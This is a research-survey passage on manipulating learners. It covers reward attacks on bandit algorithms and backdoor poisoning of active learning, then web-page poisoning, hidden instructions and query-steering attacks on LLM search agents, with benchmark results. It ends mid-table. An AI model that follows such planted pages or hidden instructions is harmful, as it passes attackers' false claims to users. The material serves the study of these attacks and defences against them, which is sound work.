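Suppose two options always give rewards of 0.9 and 0.5, and an attacker cuts the first reward to 0.4 whenever the learning algorithm UCB1 tries that option. A standard proof, reproduced in *Scale-Adaptive Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation in Classical Planning* (2023), shows that UCB1 tries a worse-looking option at most about 8 ln T / Δ² times, where T is the number of rounds and Δ is the gap in average reward. Over a million rounds with a gap of 0.1, that is 8 × 13.8 / 0.01, or about 11,000 tries, and the attacker has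 to cut the reward by 0.5 each time. A learner that tried both options equally often would try the first one 500,000 times.

| Learner | Attacker cuts 0.9 to | Tries of the better option | Attacker's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries both equally | 0.4 | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| UCB1, standard bound | 0.4 | at most about 11,000 | at most about 5,500 |
| UCB1, calculated from its scores | 0.4 | about 2,500 | about 1,250 |
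| UCB1, calculated from its scores | 0 | about 110 | about 100 |

The standard bound is loose. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves a tighter one, with a 6 in place of the 8, which gives about 8,300 tries. The counts in the last two rows come directly from the scores, because the rewards in this example never vary and UCB1 tries the first option only when its bonus makes up for the gap. The last row also shows that cutting the reward by more each time reduces the total amount cut, because UCB1 tries the option far less often. Jun and colleagues saw the same pattern in their simulations.

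UCB1 is easy to fool because it collects so little evidence about an option that looks bad. A learner that tried each option 10,000 times and then stuck with the better-looking one would also be easy to fool, with changes to its rewards totaling 5,000. Trying both options equally forever is safer, but it earns only 0.7 per round on average, whether or not anyone attacks. UCB1 earns almost 0.9 without an attack and only about 0.5 with one.

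A real attacker would rarely know the true averages. The main result of Jun and colleagues is an attack that estimates them from the intercepted rewards and adds a safety margin. The total amount by which it changes the rewards still grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. In one simulation with two options, a version of UCB picked the inferior target in all but two of 10 million rounds. Without the attack, it picked that option 156 times. The attacker could lower a reward by any amount, so one large early reduction could keep the better option's average down for a very long time. This isn't possible with star ratings or other rewards that have a minimum, and Jun and colleagues say that such cases need a new analysis.

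Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, found an attack that needs even less corruption, with a total that grows as the square root of the logarithm of the number of rounds, and proved that no attack on UCB can do much better. The ε-greedy algorithm, which usually picks the option that looks best but sometimes picks one at random, takes more corruption to manipulate. The attacker can't prevent the random picks, so he has to keep corrupting their rewards, and the total corruption must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

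### Disappointment that never gets corrected

UCB1 keeps retrying options that gave poor results, but people and organizations often don't. The organization theorists Jerker Denrell and James March called the consequence the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. People who overrate a restaurant correct the mistake when they go back, but those who underrate it stay away and don't find out they were wrong. Judgements therefore tend to become too negative, even if all the feedback is honest.

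Suppose a new restaurant serves a good meal on 70% of visits and the usual one does so on 50%. If people never return after a bad first meal, 30% of them will reject the better restaurant for good. An attacker who can spoil the first visit raises this to 100%, and he has to interfere only once, whereas against UCB1 he would have to keep interfering at longer and longer intervals. Similarly, a shopper who reads one fake report of a battery fire may rule out an honest brand and never read about it again.

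### Getting picked for labelling

In *active learning*, an algorithm picks which examples a person should label. The usual rule is *uncertainty sampling*, which picks the examples the model is least sure about. A photo that the model already classifies as a dog with 99% confidence would teach it little. The passive alternative is to label a random selection.

Müller and Böttinger (2021), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, point out that active learners are in one respect harder to poison, because the attacker's examples must be selected before they can do damage. But an attacker who knows the selection rule can design examples that it will select. Under uncertainty sampling, he needs examples that the model is uncertain about.

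Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, tested this on a classifier that had to tell handwritten fives from sixes. It started with ten labelled digits and requested one more label at a time. Before each request, an attacker with all the classifier's information added one image to the pool the classifier chose from, but nobody falsified any labels. The attacker picked the image that would help the classifier least, out of those exactly on its current boundary between the two digits. Some of the added images were visible blends of a five and a six.

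Uncertainty sampling picked the attacker's image every time. It was the best selection rule in the experiment without an attack and the worst with one. Random selection did well under attack but poorly otherwise. On a simpler problem with two attributes, the attack only delayed learning. Once the boundary was nearly right, further examples close to it could help.

Müller and Böttinger attacked a learner that used *transfer learning*, in which a large pre-trained network turns each image into a list of numbers and a small new classifier learns from those lists. They added faint noise to 500 images of different things so that the network turned them all into almost the same list of zeros. The classifier then received nearly identical lists for a bird and a horse, but with different labels, so its predictions for both were very uncertain and it could learn nothing useful from them. The attack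 requires knowledge of the pre-trained network, which is often public, but not of the classifier or the selection rule.

In a test on a standard photo collection, about one in eight images in the pool were poisoned. The learner requested 500 labels, all for poisoned images, whereas random selection would have picked about 63 poisoned images. Its accuracy fell from 86.2% to 34.7%. A classifier with one extra layer was more robust. It picked 86% of the poisoned images, and its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 70.0%. The comparison with random selection covers only the number of poisoned images picked, not accuracy, so it doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy came from letting the learner choose.

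### Backdoors

A *backdoor* makes a model give the attacker's answer whenever an input contains a hidden pattern, called a trigger, while the model works normally on everything else. Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher used active learning to plant one in *Double-Cross Attacks* (2021). They generated faint noise that made the model unsure and added it to ordinary pictures of, for example, Rottweilers. The model requested labels for these pictures, people truthfully answered "Rottweiler", and retraining taught the model to connect the noise with that answer. The attacker could then add the noise to a picture of something else and the model would answer "Rottweiler".

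This attacker could query the model but not see inside it, and used up to about 520,000 queries to design the trigger. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photos, poisoning less than 0.1% of the training examples made the model give the attacker's answer for over 90% of pictures with the trigger. On two collections of much smaller images, the average success rates were 68% and 48% when the attacker saw only the model's answers and not its confidence. The researchers also sent 1,000 images, some of them poisoned, to people through Amazon's labelling service SageMaker. All the poisoned images met the service's default criterion for human labelling. People labelled 98.1% of the poisoned images as the attacker wanted and 99.1% of the clean images correctly.

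Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, compared different selection rules on the same kind of poisoned pool, which comes closest to isolating the effect of choosing. Their attack, ALA, requires full access to the model. It starts with images that already make the model unsure, adds a faint wave pattern as the trigger, and keeps altering the images to make the model less sure still. In the following test on small photos, the attacker poisoned 0.5% of the pool and the learner could request labels for 10% of it:

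| Selection rule | Poisoned images picked | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6% | 16.4% |
| Smallest margin between the top two answers | 35.5% | 30.0% |
| Most evenly spread probabilities (entropy) | 89.4% | 43.7% |
| Lowest confidence in the top answer | 95.8% | 48.2% |

Choosing by entropy let in ten times as many poisoned images as random selection, but the attack succeeded less than three times as often. Even when all the poisoned images were forced into the first round of training, the attack succeeded only 46% of the time, because there were too few of them to have a larger effect on the model. In the setting most favourable to the attacker, the success rate was 94%.

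The attacker's advantage also depended on knowing the model. When Zhi and colleagues prepared the poisoned images on one model and used them against another, the learner picked them about as often as random selection would, and the attack's success rate fell accordingly. Models with similar accuracy can be unsure about different images.

### How much malicious noise a learner can tolerate

Active learning looks much safer in learning theory, where the standard model of an attack is *malicious noise*. Each time the learner requests an example, it gets a clean one with probability 1 − η. With probability η, the attacker, who knows everything the algorithm has done so far, supplies any example and label he likes. The learner succeeds if it misclassifies at most a fraction ε of clean examples.

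Kearns and Li proved in 1988 that no algorithm can guarantee a target error of ε if the noise rate, the share of examples an attacker controls, is above ε / (1 + ε). That limit is about 9.1% for a target error of 10%, and 0.99% for a target of 1%. Suppose two rules for spotting fake reviews disagree about only one kind of review, which makes up 10% of honest data. At a noise rate of 1/11, a learner that requests 1,000 examples gets about 909 honest ones, including about 91 of the disputed kind. The attacker sends 91 more reviews of that kind with the opposite label. The learner then has equal evidence for both rules, as with the decoy in the liar game, and whichever it picks may be wrong about 10% of honest reviews.

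Fast algorithms fell far short of this limit for decades. The early general method tolerated only a noise rate proportional to ε / d, where d is the number of attributes per example. *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Shen, 2021) credits Awasthi and colleagues (2017) with the first fast method that tolerates a rate proportional to ε for a broad family of data distributions, and that method is an active learner. *Attribute-Efficient Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Shen and Zhang, 2021) extended the result to problems where only a few attributes matter. To cut the error to a tenth, its algorithm needs about ten times as many unlabelled examples but only modestly more labels.

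These algorithms learn *linear classifiers*, which add up weighted attributes and decide by whether the total is positive or negative. They work in phases:

1. The algorithm collects unlabelled examples from a narrow band around its current boundary, where it is least sure.
2. It checks whether these examples spread out more than honest data would, and gives less weight to those responsible.
3. It requests labels and fits a new boundary close to the old one.
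4. It halves the width of the band and starts again.

The first step has the same weakness that attacks on active learning exploit, because the attacker can put all his examples in the band. With 1% noise, 10 of 1,000 examples are poisoned. These make up 9% of the examples the learner looks at if the band contains 10% of the honest examples, and 34% if it contains only 2%. The band has to shrink roughly to the size of the target error, so poisoned examples stay in the minority only if the noise rate is small compared with that error.

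The second step assumes that honest data, once centred and scaled, follow a *log-concave* distribution. This family includes the bell curve and other distributions with a single peak and thin tails. The theorems also guarantee tolerance of only some unspecified fixed fraction of ε, which could be well below the Kearns–Li limit.

Shen proved a similar result for *nasty noise*, in which the attacker inspects a whole batch of honest examples and chooses which to replace. The learner can handle this as long as it can request a fresh batch in each phase.

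### Why the attacks don't contradict the guarantees

The guarantees cover only errors on honest examples, which don't contain the trigger. Zhi and colleagues found that ALA left accuracy on clean images unchanged, and Double-Cross did not noticeably reduce it. In principle, a learner could meet Shen and Zhang's guarantee and still give the attacker's answer whenever the trigger appears.

The attack by Müller and Böttinger did damage accuracy on honest images, so it needs a different explanation. Poison made up 12.6% of their pool. At that noise rate, the Kearns–Li limit rules out any guarantee of an error below about 14%, but the attacked learner had an error of 65%. The limit is only a rough guide, since it concerns two-class problems and this one had ten classes. Most of the damage was possible because the learner did nothing like the second step above. It never checked for outliers, although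 a list of zeros is very unusual for a clean image and 500 of them would have stood out. There was also nothing to ensure that the network's output followed a log-concave distribution.

### Making the selection rule harder to exploit

Müller and Böttinger could cancel their own attack completely by retraining the pre-trained network together with the classifier, but this takes many labelled examples, which an active learner doesn't have at the start. Filtering out unusual examples conflicts with active learning, which looks for them. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also tried training a model to ignore small changes to its inputs. Their attack then succeeded 15% to 23% of the time on small photos, down from over 60%.

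Lin, Luley and Xiong (2021), in *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks*, report a case in which active selection did better than random selection. Their classifier had to distinguish aeroplanes from frogs while an attacker falsified labels. With random selection, it was right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. With active selection and extra training on deliberately altered images, it reached 89% using a third of the data. Because the method changed both the selection and the training, the improvement may not have come from active selection.

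Another defence is to make the learner's choices less predictable. In the experiment with fives and sixes, Miller and colleagues tried a mixed rule, which used uncertainty sampling for a quarter of requests and otherwise picked the example with the highest expected benefit to the classifier. Under attack, the classifier's error fell quickly and steadily, and the mixing did little harm when there was no attack. Zhi and colleagues also suggest randomizing or combining several selection rules, so that an attacker has no fixed rule to optimize against.

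Randomness helps less if the attacker can wait to see what the learner picked. Jun and colleagues mention a randomized bandit algorithm that resists corrupted rewards, but in a setting where the attacker must choose his changes to every option's reward before the algorithm picks one. *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) presents a defence against an attacker who secretly swaps the chosen option for another. The learner has to know an upper limit on the attacker's total budget. Its loss, compared with always choosing the best option, then grows no faster than that limit or the logarithm of the number of rounds, whichever is larger. An attacker with a small budget therefore can no longer control nearly every round, as he can against UCB.

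## Experiments comparing search agents with passive models

Attacks on active learners exploit a fixed rule, such as a model requesting labels for the examples where its predictions are least certain. A language model that searches the web doesn't follow such a simple rule, and it can compare claims across pages. Researchers have therefore tested the question directly by running the same model once as a search agent and once with static retrieval, with an attacker's content available to both. The search agent was usually harder to manipulate, although part of its advantage comes from the design of the tests.

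### Shopping for brands that don't exist

HAE-GEO, the benchmark that Bi and colleagues built, tests ten models on 120 shopping questions in Chinese. Half ask for a comparison or recommendation, and half ask the agent to check a brand. The ordinary pages stay the same throughout, and the researchers add one of three sets of 770 poisoned pages. All three sets promote the same invented brands, with increasing sophistication:

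1. Level 1 makes bare claims, typically in personal or community posts.
2. Level 2 works the same claims into plausible buying guides, rankings and reviews.
3. Level 3 adds false corroboration, with ratings, certificates, test reports and customer feedback spread over several kinds of site.

Bi and colleagues ran a matched comparison between a single search and up to ten rounds of searching on two of the ten models, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B. They tested both versions with an ordinary prompt and with a cautionary one that told the model to distrust unfamiliar brands and look for independent sources.

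Searching made the models less likely to endorse the invented brands in all four combinations of model and prompt, with the largest drop for Qwen3.8-27B. The reduction remained when the researchers counted only questions where both versions had seen the poisoned content. The searching versions therefore both avoided poisoned pages and handled them better when they saw them.

The searching agents were not much better at recognizing what was wrong with those pages. Another model, GPT-5.5, graded each run from 0 to 2 on whether the agent had noticed signs of manipulation, such as reviews with a common origin or untraceable certificates. Searching raised these scores only modestly, and often the difference could have been due to chance. In most of the four combinations, the answers were also no more useful to a shopper, or slightly less so. Perhaps the searching agents read about more genuine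 products and so had better things to recommend. Bi and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, the protection depends on good alternatives being available.

In one published run, a user asked whether to choose Nanga, a real brand of children's shoes, or one of two brands that the researchers had invented. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had also written the poisoned pages, ran eight searches and opened five pages. After the first round, it searched only for Nanga and found nothing. It then declined to judge Nanga and advised the user to pick between the two invented brands according to the child's age.

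HAE-GEO also tests agents where extra searches add the least risk, because a single search would probably have found poisoned content anyway. Only 64 of the 120 questions target an invented brand, and the published fooled rates (10.9%, for instance, is 7 out of 64) imply that agents encountered the poisoned content on nearly all 64. This is unsurprising, since the example questions in Bi and colleagues' paper name the brand.

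### One false passage in an encyclopedia

*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) reports a similar comparison with a much smaller attack. GPT-5-mini answered 921 factual questions using a collection of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. One version received the ten best-matching passages and had to answer. The other could run any number of searches and open individual documents. Without an attack, both were right about 92% of the time.

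For each question, Korn added a single passage that supported a particular wrong answer. A plain version just stated the wrong answer in the style of an encyclopedia. A crafted version began with the question itself, which made the search engine almost certain to return it, and then explained that many outdated sources still gave the old answer while the latest data confirmed the new one. The fooled rates below cover questions that the model answered correctly without an attack and for which its first search returned the false passage:

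| False passage | Static retrieval | Search agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 49.3% | 14.9% |
| Crafted | 81.9% | 43.8% |

The plain passage fooled search agents 70% less often than passive models, but for the crafted passage the reduction was less than 50%. An agent that finds several sources for the true answer has good reason to side with the majority, but the crafted passage gives it a reason to reject the majority's answer.

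When the search agent gave a wrong answer in response to a crafted passage, it repeated the attacker's language, such as "outdated" or "latest data", 63% of the time, compared with 34% for static retrieval. Korn takes this as a sign that searching amplifies persuasive framing. But the agent gave only 270 wrong answers, against 668 for static retrieval, so it repeated the language in fewer answers overall, about 170 compared with about 227. The questions the agent still got wrong may be those where the framing was most convincing.

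### Three set-ups and 17 models

These two comparisons cover very few models. In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 300 harmless user questions, each paired with one bad web page written by GPT-4.1-mini. The pages fell into five equal groups: advertising, misinformation, biased claims, harmful advice and indirect prompt injection.

In the static set-up, the model received the text of five Google results for the user's exact question, with each page cut off at 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words). A tool-calling agent wrote its own queries and could search up to three times. A deep-research system split the question into parts, searched for each, reviewed the results and repeated the process up to three times. In every set-up, the bad page appeared only in the first search, at the bottom of the results. The five models that went through all three set-ups had these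 attack success rates:

| Model | Static retrieval | Tool-calling | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5% | 77.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 70.8% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.1% | 65.8% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 64.8% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.9% | 4.9% | 16.1% |

All 17 models did better with tool-calling than with static retrieval. The improvement ranged from 2 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 to almost 35 for Kimi-K2. Still, the choice of model could matter more than the set-up. For example, GPT-5-mini with static retrieval was much safer than GPT-4.1-mini with deep research.

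GPT-5-mini is also the exception in the last column, where moving it from tool-calling to deep research more than tripled the attack success rate. This is possibly because the deep-research system gives each sub-question to a worker that searches once and summarizes the results, as in the static set-up. A strong model may lose more from this division of labour than it gains from the additional searches.

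Dong and colleagues selected their test cases in a way that favours the search agents. They kept a case only if the bad page had misled Qwen3-8B under static retrieval in a trial run, and did not require that the page mislead a search agent too. A tool-calling agent could also answer without searching and so never encounter the bad page.

### Choosing better or just reading more

The gains from searching don't necessarily come from choosing sources well. Dong and colleagues separated the two to some extent by changing how many searches GPT-4.1-mini could make, and by sometimes forcing it to make all of them. The table gives the attack success rates:

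| Set-up | 3 searches | 6 searches | 9 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling, free to stop early | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Tool-calling, forced to continue | 49.9% | 43.7% | 36.7% |
| Deep research, free to stop early | 63.2% | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| Deep research, forced to continue | 59.4% | 56.4% | 46.2% |

Raising the tool-calling agent's limit from three searches to nine did not change the attack success rate when the agent could decide when to stop, because it often stopped after too few. Forcing it to use all nine halved the rate. So the freedom to decide when to stop made this agent easier to manipulate. With the same number of forced searches, plain tool-calling was also safer than deep research, which suggests that the deep-research system did better in the main test largely because it searched for longer.

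Only the first search in this test returned a bad page. Later searches added only genuine results, which diluted it, so extra searches could hardly do harm. When Dong and colleagues moved the bad page to the last of three forced searches, the attack succeeded more often. Static retrieval also became safer when the model received more results per search, even though the model still had no choice in what was retrieved.

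Korn's experiment included a passive system that read far more than the search agent. It received every passage from every article found by a broad search, typically about 2,600 passages, and wrote small programs to sift through them. The crafted passage fooled it on 24.4% of questions, compared with 43.8% for the search agent. The plain passage fooled the two about equally often, at 16.1% for the passive system and 14.9% for the search agent. Korn can't determine how much of the passive system's greater resistance to the crafted passage came from the volume of genuine evidence and how much from the sifting. The passive system took a median of 80 seconds per question, while the search agent took 11.

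In another passive version, ten copies of the model each read one passage and then debated the answer. On questions it could answer correctly without an attack, the crafted passage fooled this version about as often as it fooled the search agent (45.5%). But even without an attack, it failed to commit to an answer on 41% of questions. Together, these results show that a model can get much of the protection that searching offers without choosing its own sources, but it takes longer or gives fewer usable answers.

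### Checking that doesn't lead to correction

If search agents benefit mostly from dilution, they may be missing the more powerful defence, which is to investigate a suspicious claim and drop it. Bi and colleagues measured how often this happened across all ten models. They counted independent verification only if the agent searched specifically for confirmation of the brand and then opened a page that it hadn't seen before and that the attacker hadn't written.

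With the ordinary prompt, agents did this in about 2% of the runs in which they met the poisoned content. The cautionary prompt raised the figure to about 17%, but endorsement still rose as the false evidence became more sophisticated:

| Level of false evidence, cautionary prompt | Runs with independent verification | Runs ending in endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bare claims | 17.1% | 28.6% |
| 2. Plausible guides and reviews | 17.1% | 36.3% |
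| 3. False corroboration | 17.2% | 38.6% |

Less checking therefore doesn't explain why agents failed more often at level 3. Bi and colleagues conclude that checking overturned fewer recommendations there. However, 83% of runs contained no independent check, and those runs could account for the entire ten-point rise in endorsement.

There is very little direct evidence on correction. In roughly 1,800 runs with the cautionary prompt (ten models, three levels and about 60 exposed questions for each model at each level), an agent visibly accepted a claim about an invented brand and then verified it independently only 23 times. With the ordinary prompt, there were only two such cases at each level. After verifying the claim, agents with the cautionary prompt dropped the brand in 9 of 11 cases at level 1, 6 of 9 at level 2 and 2 of 3 at level 3. Two out of three is compatible with a true rate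 anywhere between about 21% and 94%, so these figures can't show that correction gets harder at higher levels.

The paper's abstract describes the problem as verification that rarely turns into recovery. Its counts suggest that the main problem is instead that agents rarely verified the claims they had accepted, since those that did corrected themselves 17 times out of 23. Some of the recorded recoveries may also not be real. In one run about a power bank, the agent complained that a web page kept recommending the brand, and the automatic scoring mistook this complaint for the agent's own recommendation. When the agent later advised caution, the scoring counted it as a recovery. Bi and colleagues point out this error themselves.

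Noticing that a page is unreliable doesn't guarantee a safe answer either. Dong and colleagues looked at summaries of GPT-5-mini's reasoning in 842 trials with static retrieval. The attack succeeded in 19% of trials where the summary included a warning against the bad page and in 14% of trials where it didn't. The attack succeeded less often when the summary included a more general discussion of the sources' credibility (15% of trials, compared with 35% without one).

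### More thinking and more searching

Turning on the models' explicit reasoning mode helped in every case that Bi and colleagues tested. They kept the questions, pages, prompts and tools the same and pooled the three levels of attack. The fooled rates were:

| Model and prompt | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3, ordinary | 47.8% | 38.1% |
| Kimi-K3, cautionary | 30.1% | 21.3% |
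| Qwen3.8-27B, ordinary | 50.3% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, cautionary | 43.3% | 23.5% |

Reasoning also made the models better at recognizing bad evidence, while searching had barely helped. With the ordinary prompt, Kimi-K3's recognition score rose from 0.50 to 1.33 out of 2.

The cautionary prompt, by contrast, made agents search more without reliably making them safer. On average, it added 1.8 searches or opened pages per question and increased the amount of text processed by about a quarter. It also made the answers of all ten models slightly less useful. How much a model's extra effort paid off varied widely:

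| Model | Searches and pages opened, ordinary → cautionary | Fooled rate at level 3, ordinary → cautionary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.0 → 8.4 | 51.6% → 33.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 10.8 → 12.7 | 35.9% → 18.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 6.8 → 7.5 | 65.1% → 46.8% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 10.7 → 14.0 | 40.3% → 38.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 11.8 → 14.9 | 46.8% → 42.9% |

MiniMax-M3 increased its searching the most of the ten models but barely improved, while GLM-4.7-Flash increased its searching the least and improved by 18 points. Each fooled rate is based on about 60 questions and has a margin of error of around 12 points, so small differences between models mean little.

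Across the ten models with the ordinary prompt, those that searched more tended to be fooled less often, with a correlation of about −0.6 between the number of calls and the average fooled rate. But better models may both search more and judge better, and ten models are too few to separate the effect of searching from the effect of better judgment.

### The cost of extra exposure

The usual argument against searching is that it increases exposure to injected content. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that retrieve documents in several steps, warns that every step is a new opportunity to encounter such content, but does not measure how much this adds to the risk. The matched experiments allow a rough estimate of how many times greater the search agent's exposure would have to be to cancel its advantage. This is the fooled rate under static retrieval divided by the agent's fooled rate.

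In Korn's experiment, the agent could encounter the plain passage 3.3 times as often as static retrieval and still be manipulated no more often overall. For the crafted passage, this break-even ratio is only 1.9. For Dong and colleagues' tool-calling agents, it ranges from about 1.0 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.2 for GPT-4.1-mini to 4.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When poisoned pages are rare, five independent searches increase exposure almost fivefold, which would exceed all of these ratios.

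Korn's data suggest that real searches are far from independent. The first search returned the plain false passage on about 61.5% of questions for both the search agent and static retrieval. The search agent gave the attacker's answer to 105 questions, and its first search had missed the passage on only about eight of them. Static retrieval gave the attacker's answer to 302 questions, including about seven for which it never retrieved the passage. The agent's later searches therefore added almost nothing to the attacker's success. But Korn's attacker had only one passage per question, and if one query misses it, a reworded query probably will too. An attacker with more passages, such as a seller with a dozen reviews under different titles, would gain more from an agent that keeps searching.

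Dong and colleagues ran 1,000 realistic queries through Google and had GPT-4.1 look for content farms, which are sites that publish shallow articles to attract search traffic. It flagged 380 of the 8,933 results, so at most 38% of the searches returned a flagged page. Most content farms aren't attacks on AI models, so the share of searches that return deliberately poisoned pages is presumably much lower.

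### When looking something up is the trap

In some attacks, searching itself exposes the agent to manipulation. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) studies lists of options in which one item mentions a made-up concept. The attacker has published a backstory that links this concept to some kind of harm. A model that can't search can't find the backstory, but an agent that looks up the unfamiliar term may read it and be steered by it. Within each model family, the stronger models looked up the concept more often than the weaker ones. The experiment allowed only one search, so agents with more freedom might look it up even more often.

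An attacker can also link pages so that an agent that reads further finds more of the attacker's material. *EcoGEO* (2026) tested groups of linked pages that support each other's product claims. Agents that opened the entry page followed its links to more pages from the same source. In all three models tested, this arrangement influenced recommendations more than the study's other multi-page method did.

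None of the matched comparisons used attacks tailored to the type of system. Korn used the same false passages for every system, and Dong and colleagues used the same bad pages for every agent. Bi and colleagues revised their level 3 pages after early versions, stuffed with words like "official" and "certified", made agents suspicious, but they didn't design different attacks for searching and static models. Korn therefore treats the measured rates as a lower bound on what a tailored attack could achieve.

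*KidnapRAG* (2026) presents an attack designed for search agents. It too reports that such agents resist older attacks better than static retrieval does, because they can ignore poisoned documents that are only weakly relevant. The new attack uses three documents in sequence. The first attracts the agent's initial search, the second leads it to reword its query, and the third supplies false evidence for the new query. The attack worked better than earlier ones across several agent designs and models, even though the attacker could only publish documents.

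Commercial products may behave differently from these research systems. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, reviewed 34 studies of attacks, defences and failures in AI search and found none that tested poisoning from start to finish on a commercial product. Dong and colleagues excluded such products because their method has to intercept the search tool, which a product's developers can do but outside researchers generally can't.

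## Tests of web pages optimized to reach AI agents

In most of the matched experiments, the researchers made sure that the bad page appeared in the agent's results, but an attacker on the open web has to get it there. Attackers can try to push their own pages up the rankings, add text to pages that already rank well, or fill the results for a name that nobody else writes about. Tests suggest that influencing which pages the searches return, and in what order, works much better than polishing a page's wording, which often has little effect.

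### From search rankings to AI answers

Long before AI models read web pages, website owners used *search engine optimization* (SEO), which means changing a page so that search engines rank it higher. Search engines encourage some of these changes, such as descriptive page addresses, and forbid others, such as stuffing a page with keywords. A high ranking is not enough to influence an AI answer, because the model also has to use the page.

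In the 2024 paper that introduced generative engine optimization (GEO), Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote web pages to sound more authoritative, cite more sources or include more statistics. They then measured how many words of its answer a model attributed to each page. The benchmark had about 1,000 questions, each with five web pages. The model received those pages directly, so the test couldn't show whether a search would have found them.

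Pfrommer and colleagues (2024) soon tried openly hostile methods. They automated the writing of instructions that make a model favour a product, and tested them on about 1,000 products in five categories. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, reports that these instructions produced gains of 54% to 96% in a normalized ranking score, depending on the model.

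In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) attacked commercial products, including Microsoft's Bing Copilot and the AI search engine Perplexity. On their own website, they published 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news, some containing instructions hidden from human visitors. Bing recommended an invented camera 34% of the time without the hidden instructions and 59% with them. It recommended real cameras from brands such as Nikon 58% of the time in both cases. The researchers had to name their website in their questions, because no ordinary search would have found it.

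In another test, Nestaas and colleagues added a footnote to their laboratory's page on the code-hosting site GitHub, claiming that the page was the only reliable source about the laboratory. Perplexity and OpenAI's GPT-4o repeated the claim when asked about the laboratory. Bing and Perplexity often left out the laboratory's main website, although it was the top result in an ordinary search. The researchers had reported their findings to the companies in March 2024, and Microsoft added protections.

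### Rewriting pages for newer models

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested the rewriting methods from the GEO paper on more than 1,900 queries, from retail products to news and debates. It measured how much earlier a model cited a page after the rewrite. Most methods made almost no difference. The page's position in the list that the model received mattered far more, so ordinary SEO remains the better use of effort.

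Developers of newer methods report better results. *AgenticGEO* (2026) reports average gains of 46.4% from a system that adapts its rewriting strategy to each page. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) reports that its rewrites beat earlier methods without making the engine's answers less useful.

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, compared such methods on current products. They invented 80 brands and published six versions of each brand's product, with the same specifications and almost the same price. One version had the original text, and five methods each rewrote the description and reviews. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini received the addresses of all six pages and ranked the products. Claude received the text directly. The table shows how often each version came first, which would be 17% of the time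 by chance:

| Version | ChatGPT (GPT-6) | Grok | Gemini 3.6 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 2.5% | 0% | 10.0% | 44.9% |
| Rewritten using feedback from rankings | 76.3% | 67.5% | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Rewritten with a prompt tuned on product rankings | 5.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 41.0% |
| Several style changes combined | 2.5% | 8.8% | 2.5% | 7.7% |
| AgenticGEO | 3.8% | 5.0% | 8.8% | 2.6% |
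| Added statistics | 10.0% | 11.3% | 5.0% | 1.3% |

The winning method checks how a model ranks the product, revises the text and checks again. Its last phase used rankings from ChatGPT, which was also one of the models that judged the results. Claude usually ranked the resulting version last. AgenticGEO rarely came first, but it was competing with the winning method as well as the original text. It still helped somewhat on ChatGPT, where its average position was 3.8, compared with 5.3 for the original.

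Optimizing a product description can easily make it deceptive. The prompt used to write the version with added statistics allowed hypothetical data, and all 80 descriptions included numbers that the product's specifications didn't support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention".

Kong and colleagues also gave the engines only the address of a page listing the brand's products, leaving them to open the individual pages themselves. The winning version's share of first places fell from 76% to 46% on ChatGPT but rose slightly on Grok, from 68% to 71%. The results for Gemini are hard to interpret. With equal prices, the winning version came first for 83% of brands when the addresses were in random order, but for only 24% and 29% when they were in a fixed order and its reverse. Order alone can hardly explain this, since a random order should give a result between those of the two fixed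 orders.

### Pages that keep turning up

All these rewriting tests supplied the pages or their addresses. On the open web, an attacker would first have to predict what the agent will search for. This is hard because users phrase the same question in many ways, and an agent turns each question into several queries that can change from one run to the next.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that agents' queries vary but, for many topics, keep returning the same few pages. The public can add text to some of these pages, so an attacker can leave a comment on one that already ranks well and wait for agents to find it.

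Zhang and colleagues ran 176 questions through three open-source research systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The questions formed 11 clusters, each with differently worded requests on one topic, such as cancelling a Comcast subscription or finding a good Mexican restaurant. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the systems retrieved came from sites where the public can post, and more than half of those came from Reddit. In at least 10 of the 11 clusters, every system retrieved some of these pages for more than one question. OmniThink, for example, found the same YouTube video for 11 questions that compared products.

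To test an attack without posting anything, Zhang and colleagues intercepted the search results. Whenever a real search returned the target page, their software added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the snippet. If the search didn't return the page, nothing happened. With one target page per cluster, the results were:

| System | Pages retrieved per question | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Reports naming the invented product, among those runs | Reports naming it, among all runs |
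|---|---|---|---|---|
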